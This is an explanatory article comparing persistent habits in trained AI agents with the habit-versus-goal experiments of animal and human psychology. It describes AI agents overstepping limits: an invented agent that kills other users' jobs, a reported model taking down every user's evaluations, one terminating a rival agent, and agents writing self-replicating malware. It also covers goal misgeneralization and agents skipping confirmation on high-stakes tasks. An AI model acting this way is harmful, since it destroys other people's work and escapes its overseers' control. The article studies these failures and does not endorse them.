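# Habits in trained AI agents that outlast the purpose they once served

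## What does it mean for a behavior to outlast its purpose?

An AI agent is a program that acts over many steps, and what it observes at each step depends partly on its earlier actions. The usual example today is a language model that can run commands on a computer. Developers build such agents largely through training, in which the agent tries actions, the training procedure scores the results, and actions that led to high scores become more likely. An agent can therefore learn a behavior because it is useful and continue it after it stops being useful. The user may no longer want the result, or the obstacle that the behavior removed may be gone.

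Psychologists call this habit in people and animals, and they contrast it with goal-directed action. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) write that people or animals choose a goal-directed action for the outcome they expect from it, whereas a habitual action starts in response to a cue that was present when the action earned its reward, whatever the outcome is now worth. With AI agents, the distinction matters most where the behavior does damage, because an agent that is still pursuing a goal will react to countermeasures differently from one that is repeating an old response.

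### Policies, rewards and frozen weights

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written as a function $\pi: S \to \Delta_A$ that gives, for every state, a probability distribution over the possible actions, such as 0.7 for "run the program" and 0.3 for "check the disk first". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself, since it computes the probabilities for that token.

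Training does not aim at the next reward alone. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of the discounted return,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now adds $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. An action that earns nothing in itself can be well worth taking for what it leads to, and training will then make it more frequent.

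The policy is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Once developers stop adjusting the weights, the policy is frozen, as it is in most deployed models. A frozen policy can still behave differently on different occasions because, as Schulz and Scheuber note, a model's reply depends on its weights, its context (the text available to it) and a random draw. But if an action stops being useful after the freeze, no update will make it less likely.

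Some agents keep memory files, which are notes they write to themselves and read in later sessions, so a behavior can persist without any change in the weights. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six frontier models with and without such notes. After users had asked an agent to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, it also skipped confirmation on simulated high-stakes tasks. The behavior outlasted the situation it was meant for, but it depended on the notes and does not carry over to a session without them. The harder case is a behavior that persists in a fresh conversation with no notes, because it must then come from the weights.

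### Means, ends and cached means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes a terminal goal, which someone pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which is a means to something further. In its example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes one reason for the other will cook the wrong dinners. An instrumental goal in this sense does not motivate anyone apart from the further goal it serves. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot gets out of the way of a truck because it works out that it can't fetch coffee if it is crushed, not because it fears death or has an instinct for self-preservation.

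In reinforcement learning, a state's reward is what the agent receives there, and its value is roughly the reward the agent can expect from there onward if it acts well. A state that is purely a means to an end has no reward of its own but has high value, and it loses that value if the end is removed. However, a frozen policy stores the probability of each action, and even then those probabilities can stay exactly as training left them.

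A *cached means* is a behavior that training reinforced because it served an end, and that now runs whether or not that end is present. The term comes from computing, where a cache stores the result of an earlier calculation so that the machine need not repeat it. Whether such a behavior should still be called "instrumental" is disputed. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes how a cached means could develop. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing trash, seeking it and putting it away, but need not give the agent any view about how good a tidy room is. This argument concerns what training tends to build, and does not establish how often real agents turn out that way.

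### An invented example: the job-killing agent

Suppose a company trains an agent to run data-processing tasks on a shared computer. Every training task has a deadline and needs 40 gigabytes of memory, but other users' jobs always leave only 10 gigabytes free. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it finishes on time and 0 if it does not. Early in training, it sometimes happens to kill the other jobs, destroying their unsaved work. This frees enough memory for the agent to finish and earn the reward, and the training update makes it more likely to kill jobs again. By the end of training, it kills other users' jobs at the start of nearly every task. The company then freezes the agent's weights and moves it to a machine with 200 gigabytes free, where it keeps killing jobs even though it no longer needs to free memory.

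The company never rewarded killing jobs in itself, but at least two rules would have earned the same score. One is to kill other users' jobs whenever they appear in the list. The other is to kill them when the task needs more memory than is free and killing them would release enough. During training, memory was always short and killing jobs always helped, so both rules led to the same action every time and the reward could not favor either. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in agents that learn by imitating recorded examples. A model can predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the user's request or by continuing a familiar sequence of clicks.

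Distinguishing the two rules requires removing the reason for killing while leaving the cue in place. Three methods do this, and each removes a different part of the reason.

- *Free memory.* The means is unnecessary. The task still matters and killing jobs would still release memory, but the agent already has more than it needs.
- *Canceled task.* The end is worthless. Memory is short and killing would release it, but the user has withdrawn the task and nobody gains if it finishes. (Psychologists call the corresponding test on animals outcome devaluation.)
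- *Broken link.* The task matters and memory is short, but the computer now gives each user a fixed share, so killing someone else's job releases nothing that the agent can use.

In each case the agent must see the relevant fact (the memory reading, the cancellation notice, or the rule about fixed shares). Otherwise a failure to stop would show only that it did not know. If the agent sees the fact and kills the jobs anyway, the second rule is no longer a good description of what it learned. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a real counterpart to the free-memory variant, a useless key that influenced a grid-world agent.

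Some real incidents resemble the invented one, but their causes are unclear. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that a researcher asked an early version of that model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model took down every user's similar evaluations along with it, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic classes this as recklessness, but the description fits a stored shortcut about as well as it fits simple carelessness. The Japanese trade outlet ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), reports a test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and for standing on their tasks. Mythos 5, a later model, forcibly terminated a rival agent. The agents really were competing, so the action still served a purpose. Finding out whether it was a stored shortcut would require rerunning the test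 with nothing left to compete for.

### Three things that look the same from outside

When the agent kills jobs on a half-empty machine, it might be acting on a cached means. It might also now value killing jobs for its own sake, be pursuing some other goal, or have made a mistake, and the log could look the same in each case.

Take first the possibility that the means has become a terminal goal. One way to get there is for the people who set the reward to pay for the means. Marklund and colleagues study what follows when a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ mixes the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$. Up to scale and shift, their definition is

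$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1 as the degree of mixing. Their example has three states. A common state earns 0 and takes a long time to leave. From it the agent reaches an instrumental state that costs 1 and leads on to a terminal state worth a large amount $M$, after which the agent is back in the common state. The right policy keeps going round. Now let the proxy pay $M/20$ in the instrumental state. With $M = 20$, an agent that stays there collects 1 per step by the proxy, while the true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible. Because the terminal state comes round so rarely, staying wins. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, produces the result once $M$ is large enough and the common state slow enough to leave.

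That agent keeps pursuing the means because it is rewarded for doing so. The job-killing agent never had such a reward, so it is less likely to have killing jobs as its goal, but it still could, since an agent can come to pursue things that its reward did not single out. The three variants can't settle the question. An agent whose goal is to kill jobs would do so whether memory is free, the task is canceled or shares are fixed, and so would an agent that had cached job-killing as a means.

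When an agent is actively pursuing a different goal, the AI safety literature calls it goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows that it can happen even when the feedback in training was correct. In one experiment, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order and trained beside an expert that always got the order right. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always got it wrong, and the agent followed that one instead. The job-killing agent might likewise have learned the goal of finishing ahead of other users, in which case killing their jobs would serve that goal no matter how much memory was free.

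The 2022 paper's definition requires only that the model behave *as though* it were optimizing an unintended goal. A cached means could meet this definition, at least while the circumstances stay the same. "Follow the partner" might be an end the agent pursues or a response triggered by seeing a partner, and following the anti-expert is consistent with either explanation.

Better evidence of live pursuit comes from behavior that changes when the reasons for it change. Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) describes an experiment in which three Claude agents worked on one software project under contradictory instructions, none of them knowing about the others. Each took the others' work for obstruction, and they escalated to self-replicating malware. Some agents then worked out that the conflict came from incompatible orders and not from hostility.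 They agreed truces, deleted the malicious code and asked for a human. Sabotage that ends when its supposed justification collapses does not look like a habit. (It is a press summary, though, and the models differed a good deal: Mythos 5 reached peace in 98% of cases, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tended to use force.)

The behavior could also be a plain error. The agent may have mistaken the used-memory column for the free-memory column. It is still trying to finish on time and still kills jobs only when it thinks memory is short, but it is wrong about how much memory is free. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term capability misgeneralization for a policy that acts incompetently outside its training conditions, and contrasts this with a policy that competently advances an unintended goal. A cached means doesn't fit neatly into either category, because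 an agent with one kills the jobs competently but advances no goal by doing so.

### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations fit the log, but they lead to different predictions about what happens next. The table lists these predictions for the invented agent, using "finish ahead of other users" as an example of the other goal.

| Explanation | The computer refuses the kill command | A user says not to kill other people's jobs | A new computer lists jobs in an unfamiliar format |
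|---|---|---|---|
| Cached means | Repeats the command or carries on with the task | Stops, or lapses into the old command; does not look for a substitute | Kills less often, even where memory really is short |
| Killing is a terminal goal | Looks for another way, such as deleting files that the jobs need | Has a reason to evade the order or hide what it does | Works out the new format and resumes |
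| Another goal: finishing ahead of others | Looks for another way to get ahead, which may spare the jobs | Has a reason to slow the jobs down without killing them | Kills wherever that puts it ahead |
| Plain error about memory | Looks for memory elsewhere | Complies, and may report that memory is short | Depends on whether it reads the new display correctly |

These are tendencies, not strict tests. An agent with a real goal but little skill may fail to find a way around a refused command, and so appear to act from habit. A stored behavior may also include its own workaround if refusals were common in training. An order to stop is a poor test by itself, because any of the four kinds of agent might obey it. What the agent does instead is better evidence. If it leaves the jobs running after the order but quietly cuts their share of the processor, it has found a new means to some end, which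 we would not expect from a response tied to the old cue.

The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model would probably reduce incompetent behavior, but if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, it could make matters worse by helping the agent plan. It might have no effect on a cached means, since the agent does not consult a forecast before it acts. Giving the job-killing agent a more accurate memory display would correct a misreading but would not change a habit. If the agent is trying to beat the other users, the display might only help it choose which jobs to kill.

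## How do psychologists tell a habit from a goal-directed action?

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to tell habits from goal-directed actions mostly by making the outcome worthless and watching whether the action stops. The canceled task in the job-killing example is the same kind of test. If the action stops, that is good evidence that it was goal-directed, but the result is much harder to interpret if the action continues.

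### The devaluation experiment

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first version of the test, outcome devaluation, in 1981. It has three stages.

1. *Training.* A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. *Devaluation.* Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rat eat pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings it eats far fewer. Control rats get the same pellets and the same illness at separate times, so they keep their taste for the food.
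3. *Test.* The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenters count its presses.

Pressing the lever has never brought the rat a pellet it disliked, so to press less than the control rats, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. After moderate training, rats do press less. Their pressing must therefore depend on what they expect it to bring and how much they currently want that.

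The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it did, a rat would press, get a nasty pellet and press less the next time, even if its pressing were pure habit, because bad consequences can weaken a response in an animal that does not anticipate them. Without pellets, the rats learn nothing new about the food, so any difference between the groups has to come from what they already knew.

Withholding food complicates the test, though, because all the rats gradually stop pressing when none arrives. Researchers therefore look at the difference in pressing between the groups. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that this difference is often largest early in the test and shrinks as pressing declines. A researcher who analyzes only the first few minutes may conclude that the behavior is goal-directed, while one who analyzes the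 whole session may conclude that it is a habit.

Instead of making the rat ill, experimenters can feed it until it is full. But a rat that has only eaten the pellets when hungry may not know that they are less appealing on a full stomach. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats tested when they were not hungry pressed less than hungry rats only if they had also eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and test. Researchers therefore usually add a consumption test, in which they offer the food freely and conclude that the devaluation worked if the animal turns it down.

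### Overtraining and broken links

Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained for much longer kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this the overtraining effect, and it is the main reason for thinking that repetition turns actions into habits.

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a rat forms two kinds of association as it learns to press a lever for food pellets. One links the press to the pellet, and goal-directed control depends on it. The other links the lever and its surroundings to the press, and it strengthens with repetition until the sight of the lever is enough to make the rat press it, whether or not the rat still wants the pellet. Brain studies support the idea of two systems. According to Watson and colleagues, disabling the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, makes rats respond habitually, and disabling the neighboring dorsolateral striatum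 makes habitual rats goal-directed again.

The theory also predicts that a habit should survive a break in the link between action and outcome. Testing this is called contingency degradation, and it corresponds to the broken-link variant of the job-killing example. The pellet is as good as ever, but pressing no longer makes a difference to whether one arrives. A common way to arrange this is to give away free pellets. The strength of the link is

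$$\Delta P = P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{no press}).$$

If a press brings a pellet one time in ten and waiting brings nothing, $\Delta P$ is 0.1. If pellets also arrive one time in ten when the rat waits, $\Delta P$ is 0, and a goal-directed rat should stop pressing. Researchers measure pressing while the new arrangement is in place, so the rat has to learn of the change by experience. A slow decline in pressing could therefore come from a goal-directed rat that is still learning the new rule or from a habit that is weakening. Watson and colleagues count insensitivity to a broken link between action and reward as one of the two hallmarks of habit, alongside insensitivity to devaluation, but note that most studies use only devaluation.

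### How the reward schedule matters

How quickly habits appear depends on the schedule that controls when pressing the lever delivers food. A ratio schedule delivers a pellet after a number of presses, such as ten on average. An interval schedule delivers one for the first press after some time has passed, such as ten seconds on average. If a rat doubles its rate from 30 to 60 presses a minute, it gets 6 pellets a minute instead of 3 on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule it goes only from about 5.4 to about 5.7, because pressing faster doesn't shorten the scheduled wait.

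Rats on interval schedules become insensitive to devaluation sooner than rats on ratio schedules. Dickinson's explanation was that pressing faster or slower on an interval schedule hardly changes the supply of food, so the rat gets little evidence that pressing matters. The same reasoning could explain the overtraining effect, because after long practice a rat presses so steadily that it rarely sees what happens when it presses less. On this account, habits should also form on ratio schedules, but later.

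That last prediction has not held up well. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) overtrained rats on two kinds of ratio schedule and found that the rats remained goal-directed and, if anything, seemed to become more so with training. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods don't form habits either, according to Watson and colleagues. They find this awkward for a theory of human habits, because people form plenty of habits while surrounded by choices.

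Even when overtraining does have its effect, repeating the action may not be the cause. A second experiment in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* traced the resistance of overtrained rats to their greater experience of eating the pellets while hungry, not to the extra lever pressing. That result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each rewarded press strengthens the response a little.

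### Does overtraining produce habits in people?

For years the evidence that overtraining produces habits in people came from one experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner. Some trained for one day and some for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and returned to pressing the keys with no snacks on offer. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

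*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failures to produce the same effect. Two of the experiments repeated Tricomi's design outside the scanner, and the other three used different tasks. Each compared shorter with longer training. The Bayes factor in the last column shows how many times better the data fit a model in which the length of training makes no difference to the devaluation effect than one in which it does. A value below 1 favors a difference.

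| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenters disconnected one electrode | 1.77 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece | 0.71 |
| Press a key for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Some coins now cost points | 4.04 |
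| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill | 3.96 |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill | 3.71 |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74% on the side where they could no longer get a shock and by only 2% on the other. The longer-trained group was not reliably worse at telling the sides apart. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the group with the most training adjusted about as well as the group with the least, which is not the pattern expected of a habit. The Amsterdam researchers added a second test that showed each picture for only 0.8 seconds, on the theory that people rely more on habit when rushed. Participants pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the snack they still wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other, regardless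 of how long they had trained.

Null results like these don't prove that human habits are rare. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days in a laboratory may be too short to form one. They suggest that the scanner, which is noisy and perhaps stressful, could have made Tricomi's participants more likely to act out of habit.

Larger studies have since tested both the effect and the scanner explanation. In *Determining the effects of training duration*, Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in four laboratories with more than 300 people, using a preregistered analysis (one fixed in advance). Training had no significant effect at any site. When they pooled their data with the earlier studies, the standardized effect of devaluation was 0.54 after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training. The difference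 is in the direction that habit theory predicts, but it is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Rani Gera's team later ran the experiment inside a scanner and got much the same result, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to the lack of a scanner.

Another explanation, from Pool and colleagues, is that one day of training may have already turned most people's pressing into a habit, leaving little for two more days to add. When they looked at individuals instead of averages, about a third of participants had clearly adjusted to the devaluation, while about two thirds pressed nearly as often for the devalued snack as for the other one. People under more emotional stress seemed to form the habit sooner. But this analysis was exploratory, and many participants may have kept pressing because they still wanted the devalued snack.

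Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested that possibility by replacing the snacks with money. After training, they told participants that one of the two rewards would now reduce their earnings. Someone who is full of popcorn may still collect it to eat later, but has no such reason to collect a reward that loses money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly adjusted their behavior, and most of the other 36 adjusted at least a little. Longer training made clear adjustment more likely (40 of 52 people, against 31 of 55 with short training), the reverse of what a habit account predicts. The stress finding did not reappear.

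The same researchers reanalyzed the data from the snack studies and found that people whose liking for the devalued snack dropped less also changed their pressing less. The correlations were weak, at 0.20 in the data of Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in Gera's. An incomplete loss of appetite therefore explains some of the apparent habits but leaves much of the variation unexplained, though a single rating is a crude measure of how much someone wants a snack. The money experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the devaluation method itself. However, it also used different participants and a different reward from the earlier studies, so the change in method was not the only difference between them.

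### Other reasons for failing the test

The devaluation test measures how much an action depends on the current value of its outcome. A subject may keep pressing for an outcome that has lost its value either because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak, and the number of presses is the same in both cases. Gillan, Otto and colleagues call this the method's key limitation in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), and they tried to find out which of the two causes was at work.

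In one experiment, 90 people played an online game for gold and silver coins. Each choice usually led to one picture and occasionally to another, and each picture had its own changing chance of paying a coin. Suppose a player makes a choice, lands on the unusual picture and wins. If the player repeats whatever paid off, a strategy psychologists call model-free, they will make the same choice again. A model-based player, who uses knowledge of which choice usually leads to which picture, will switch, since the other choice is more likely to lead back to the winning picture. The researchers then announced that the container for one color of coin was full, so those coins were worthless, although every choice still cost a cent.

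Players who planned better, as shown by their greater use of the map, were better at holding back from worthless coins. How strongly players repeated rewarded actions made no difference (the estimated relation was −0.003). If failing the test reflected a strong habit, and model-free learning produced that habit, the players who relied most on past reward should have failed more often.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse than others on devaluation tests. Researchers have often taken this as evidence of excessive habits, but De Wit and colleagues think impaired goal-directed control is a better explanation. In one earlier study, patients' failures correlated with poor knowledge of which action led to which outcome, but not with how well they knew which action went with which cue. Healthy people may form equally strong habits but override them.

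An animal can also fail the devaluation test because it hasn't yet learned what the action brings. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats showed no reliable effect of devaluation after two or eight training sessions but a clear one after sixteen. The more natural explanation is that in the early sessions the rats did not yet connect the lever with that particular food. A simple reading of the test would instead imply that they began with a habit and then acquired a goal.

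Cues also make habits harder to identify. De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which people learn that one key earns popcorn and another earns chocolate, and separately learn that a certain picture goes with popcorn. When the picture appears, they favor the popcorn key, even if they have eaten their fill of popcorn. This looks like a habit, but they never practiced pressing that key in response to that picture. The picture makes them think of popcorn, and that thought makes them more likely to press the key, whether or not they want any.

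Watson and colleagues add confusion, apathy and simple exploration to the list. An animal that notices the lever has stopped working may press it to find out what is going on. They also object to the statistics, because researchers usually infer a habit from finding no difference between devalued and valued outcomes, and a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real difference.

### How a planner can fail the test

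All of these problems concern animals or people who plan poorly or with bad information, or who still want the outcome after it has been devalued. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) shows that even an agent that only plans, with no habit system, can keep working for an outcome that has lost its value. It does so because it sorts its experience into separate situations, each with its own rules, and has to infer which situation it is in, a process called latent cause inference.

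A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent has eaten the lever's pellets $n$ times with no ill effects. It estimates the chance of illness as one plus the number of bad meals, divided by two plus the number of all meals. In the familiar situation this gives $1/(n+2)$. In a new situation, where it has no experience, it gives 1/2. Before each meal the agent also allows a 20% chance that the situation is new. Now it eats a pellet and falls ill. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the situation is new becomes

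$$\frac{0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{n+2}}.$$

After 8 good meals, the agent puts the probability that its situation has changed at about 56%. It remains unsure, so the illness also lowers its estimate of the pellets that the lever delivers. After 98 good meals, the probability is about 93%, because illness is so unlike the agent's long experience of the lever that a change of situation explains it much better. The agent therefore attributes nearly all of the illness to the new situation, and its estimate for the lever chamber barely changes.

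In the test, the agent is back in the training chamber with the same lever and light, so it infers that the old situation has returned. It predicts that pressing the lever will bring a harmless pellet, and it presses. If the experimenters offer it pellets where it fell ill, it infers that it is in the bad situation and refuses them. The agent therefore uses planning in both tests, even though it passes the consumption test and fails the lever test.

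Garrett and colleagues call the result an ersatz habit. It appears after overtraining, depends on the surroundings and leaves the consumption test intact, just like the habits that experimenters report in rats. The demonstration is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real animals reason this way. But it means that an animal with no habit could produce the standard pattern of results, including the usual control. One way to tell an ersatz habit from a real one would be to make the food aversive in the training chamber itself. A planner would then have less reason to connect the illness with somewhere else, whereas a real habit should be unaffected as long as the rat gets no practice at the lever. The same difficulty arises with the job-killing agent, which may read the cancellation notice and still take it to be about some other task.

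### Positive marks of habit

Because so many things can make an animal fail the devaluation test, a better approach is to look for an effect that habits have and plans don't. An obvious candidate is an effect of repetition. Nebe, Giesen and colleagues had 220 people practice a task on five consecutive days and tested them on the fifth. The more often participants had made a choice in training, the more likely they were to make it again and the faster they made it. The task is based on the idea that a habit grows stronger the more often the behavior is repeated. A stronger habit should then produce a larger measured effect, so researchers don't have to infer the habit from the absence of an effect. But people also choose better-rewarded options more often, so an effect of frequency is evidence of habit only if the experiment can separate it from the effect of reward.

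Psychologists can also use time pressure to identify a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments that control how long people have to prepare a response. When participants had to answer almost at once, they gave the old, practiced response, but the same people answered correctly when they had more time. Their errors are therefore hard to explain as not knowing the right answer or not wanting to give it. The result also suggests why standard tests find so few habits in people, since those tests give participants time to stop and think.

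Habits should also be tied to the places where they formed. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people were given stale popcorn. Those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more than others in a movie theater, but not in a meeting room. Poor planning alone would not explain that difference, since the popcorn was just as stale in both places. A latent-cause planner might still behave this way if it expected better popcorn in a theater, at least until it tasted the popcorn.

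Asking people directly is less reliable. In the Amsterdam experiment of de Wit and colleagues, participants who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they pressed without having to consciously remember to, yet they adjusted to the devaluation as well as the others did. They may have formed a habit that the test missed, or they may just have become fluent at something they were still doing on purpose. Speed is ambiguous in the same way, because practice also makes deliberate actions faster. Watson and colleagues also note that many of these measures have no clear threshold at which an action becomes a habit. They suspect that there may not be one, since a rat could switch between habitual and goal-directed action from one press to the next, and an average over the whole test would make its behavior look half habitual.

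## How can training store a behavior without the purpose it served?

A reinforcement learner can record how much reward an action has tended to bring without recording what the reward was for. If the outcome later loses its value, the record doesn't change, and the agent keeps acting on it. This is the usual computational explanation of habit. It comes largely from *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005), which used it to explain why rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want.

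### Stored values and forward search

Daw and colleagues compare two ways of working out what an action is worth. A model-free agent looks up a stored number. Over many attempts, it has learned roughly how much total reward follows each action in each situation, and it keeps only that total. A model-based agent keeps a model of its surroundings that records what each action leads to and how much reward each place offers. To choose an action, it uses the model to simulate possible sequences of actions and adds up the rewards it expects from each.

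Looking up a stored value is faster and takes less memory than searching forward, where errors build up as the search gets longer. But a planner can respond at once when something changes, because it recalculates the value each time. A stored value of 0.9 for pressing a lever doesn't show whether the lever used to bring food, water or money.

The survey by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), *Predictive representations*, gives the standard rule for learning such numbers, which is called Q-learning. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent adjusts the stored value $Q(s,a)$:

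$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the stored value. The agent updates before the episode ends, moving the old value toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The value of that next action is also a stored value, which may be out of date.

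### The job-killing agent in numbers

The job-killing agent from the invented example faces two decisions. In the first state, other users' jobs are running, and the agent can either kill them or start its task immediately. Starting immediately always fails in training because there is too little free memory. Killing the jobs takes the agent to a second state with enough free memory, where it can run the task, finish and earn a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all stored values start at 0.

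The first time the agent kills the jobs and finishes the task, the value of running the task rises to 0.5. The value of killing the jobs stays at 0, because the agent had not yet learned that free memory was worth anything when it killed them. In the second such episode, the value of killing rises to about 0.23 and the value of running to 0.75. In the third, killing reaches 0.45 and running about 0.88. With enough practice, the value of running settles at 1 and the value of killing at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The value of starting the task straight away stays at 0.

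The trainers then stop rewarding the agent for finishing the task. They put it on a machine with free memory and no other jobs, so it takes only the last step, running the task. Each time it finishes without a reward, the value of running the task halves, and after several runs it is close to 0. The value of killing jobs is still 0.9, because the rule adjusts only the action the agent has just taken, and it has not killed any jobs during these runs. When the trainers return the agent to the shared computer, it compares 0.9 for killing jobs with 0 for starting the task straight away, and kills the jobs.

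A planner with the same experience has learned that finishing is worth 0. It predicts that killing the jobs would free memory and let it finish, so it values killing them at $0.9 \times 0 = 0$. Starting straight away is also worth 0, and these rewards don't count the other users' lost work, so the planner has no reason to prefer either option. Any penalty for killing the jobs, however small, would make sparing them the better choice.

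A frozen agent keeps the outdated value, because only further training would correct it. If training continued, the agent would kill the jobs, arrive in a state that it now values at 0, and lower the value of killing them from 0.9 to 0.45, then to about 0.23, and so on.

In the free-memory variant, even continued training may not remove the habit. Suppose the agent recognizes its situation by the list of running jobs and ignores the memory reading. On the machine with 200 gigabytes free, starting immediately would earn 1, while killing the jobs first is worth only 0.9 because it delays the reward by a step. But the agent still has a stored value of 0 for starting immediately, because that always failed earlier in training. So it kills the jobs, finishes its task and receives the reward, which confirms the value of 0.9. Unless it sometimes tries starting immediately, it will not find out that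 killing the jobs is unnecessary.

These calculations treat the agent's memory as a table with one row for each situation, but a neural network has no such table. A screen that shows a cancellation notice is strictly a new situation, so the network's response depends on how its training generalizes. An agent that never saw such a notice in training might ignore it and respond to the familiar list of jobs, or it might have learned enough about cancellations elsewhere to stop. The calculations show how a learned value can persist after the reason for it is gone, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a particular network behaves that way.

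### When a stored value wins

An animal with both kinds of control needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their model, each controller produces a probability distribution over the value of an action. The agent takes the mean of the narrower distribution as the action's value, and is more likely to choose actions with higher values.

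Early in training, the planner's estimates are less uncertain than the stored values. A single pellet changes the planner's model, and therefore its estimate for every action that leads to the pellet. Stored values update only one step back at a time, which is why the value of killing the jobs stayed at 0 after the first success. The planner's advantage shrinks with long practice, and its calculation errors remain, growing with every step it has to search. Neither controller's uncertainty reaches zero, because both allow for the possibility that the task will change.

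Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to the food tray. With more training, stored values came to control the lever press but not the visit to the tray, which is one step closer to the food and needs less search. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two different foods, its experience was divided between them, and the planner kept control of both steps. Real rats show a similar pattern, but the evidence on tray visits is thin because the difference in the experiment that Daw and colleagues rely on reached significance only in data that combined the normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

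As in the two-food result, participants in the snack experiments worked for two different outcomes, which on this theory should have helped keep them goal-directed. The failure to produce habits in these people is therefore less damaging to the theory, but it can't support the theory either, because we would expect the same result if people didn't form habits.

Daw and colleagues see a habit as a sensible way to save effort. Both controllers pursue the same rewards, and the stored value takes over where it is likely to be more accurate. They also predict that unexpected changes in the task will favor the planner, because relevant experience becomes scarce again. An AI agent lacks this arrangement unless its developers build it or training happens to produce it. An agent with only stored tendencies has no planner to take over when those tendencies go out of date.

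The two kinds of control can also work together on a single decision. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning programs often search a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond. Suppose the job-killing agent plans this way and has a stored value of 1 for "enough free memory". If the user cancels the task, the agent's calculation doesn't change, because its search stops before it reaches the finished task. If the computer then refuses the kill command, the agent may well look for another way to free memory. This would look like active pursuit of a goal, and up to a point it would be, but the value the agent placed on free memory would be left over from training.

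### Between the two

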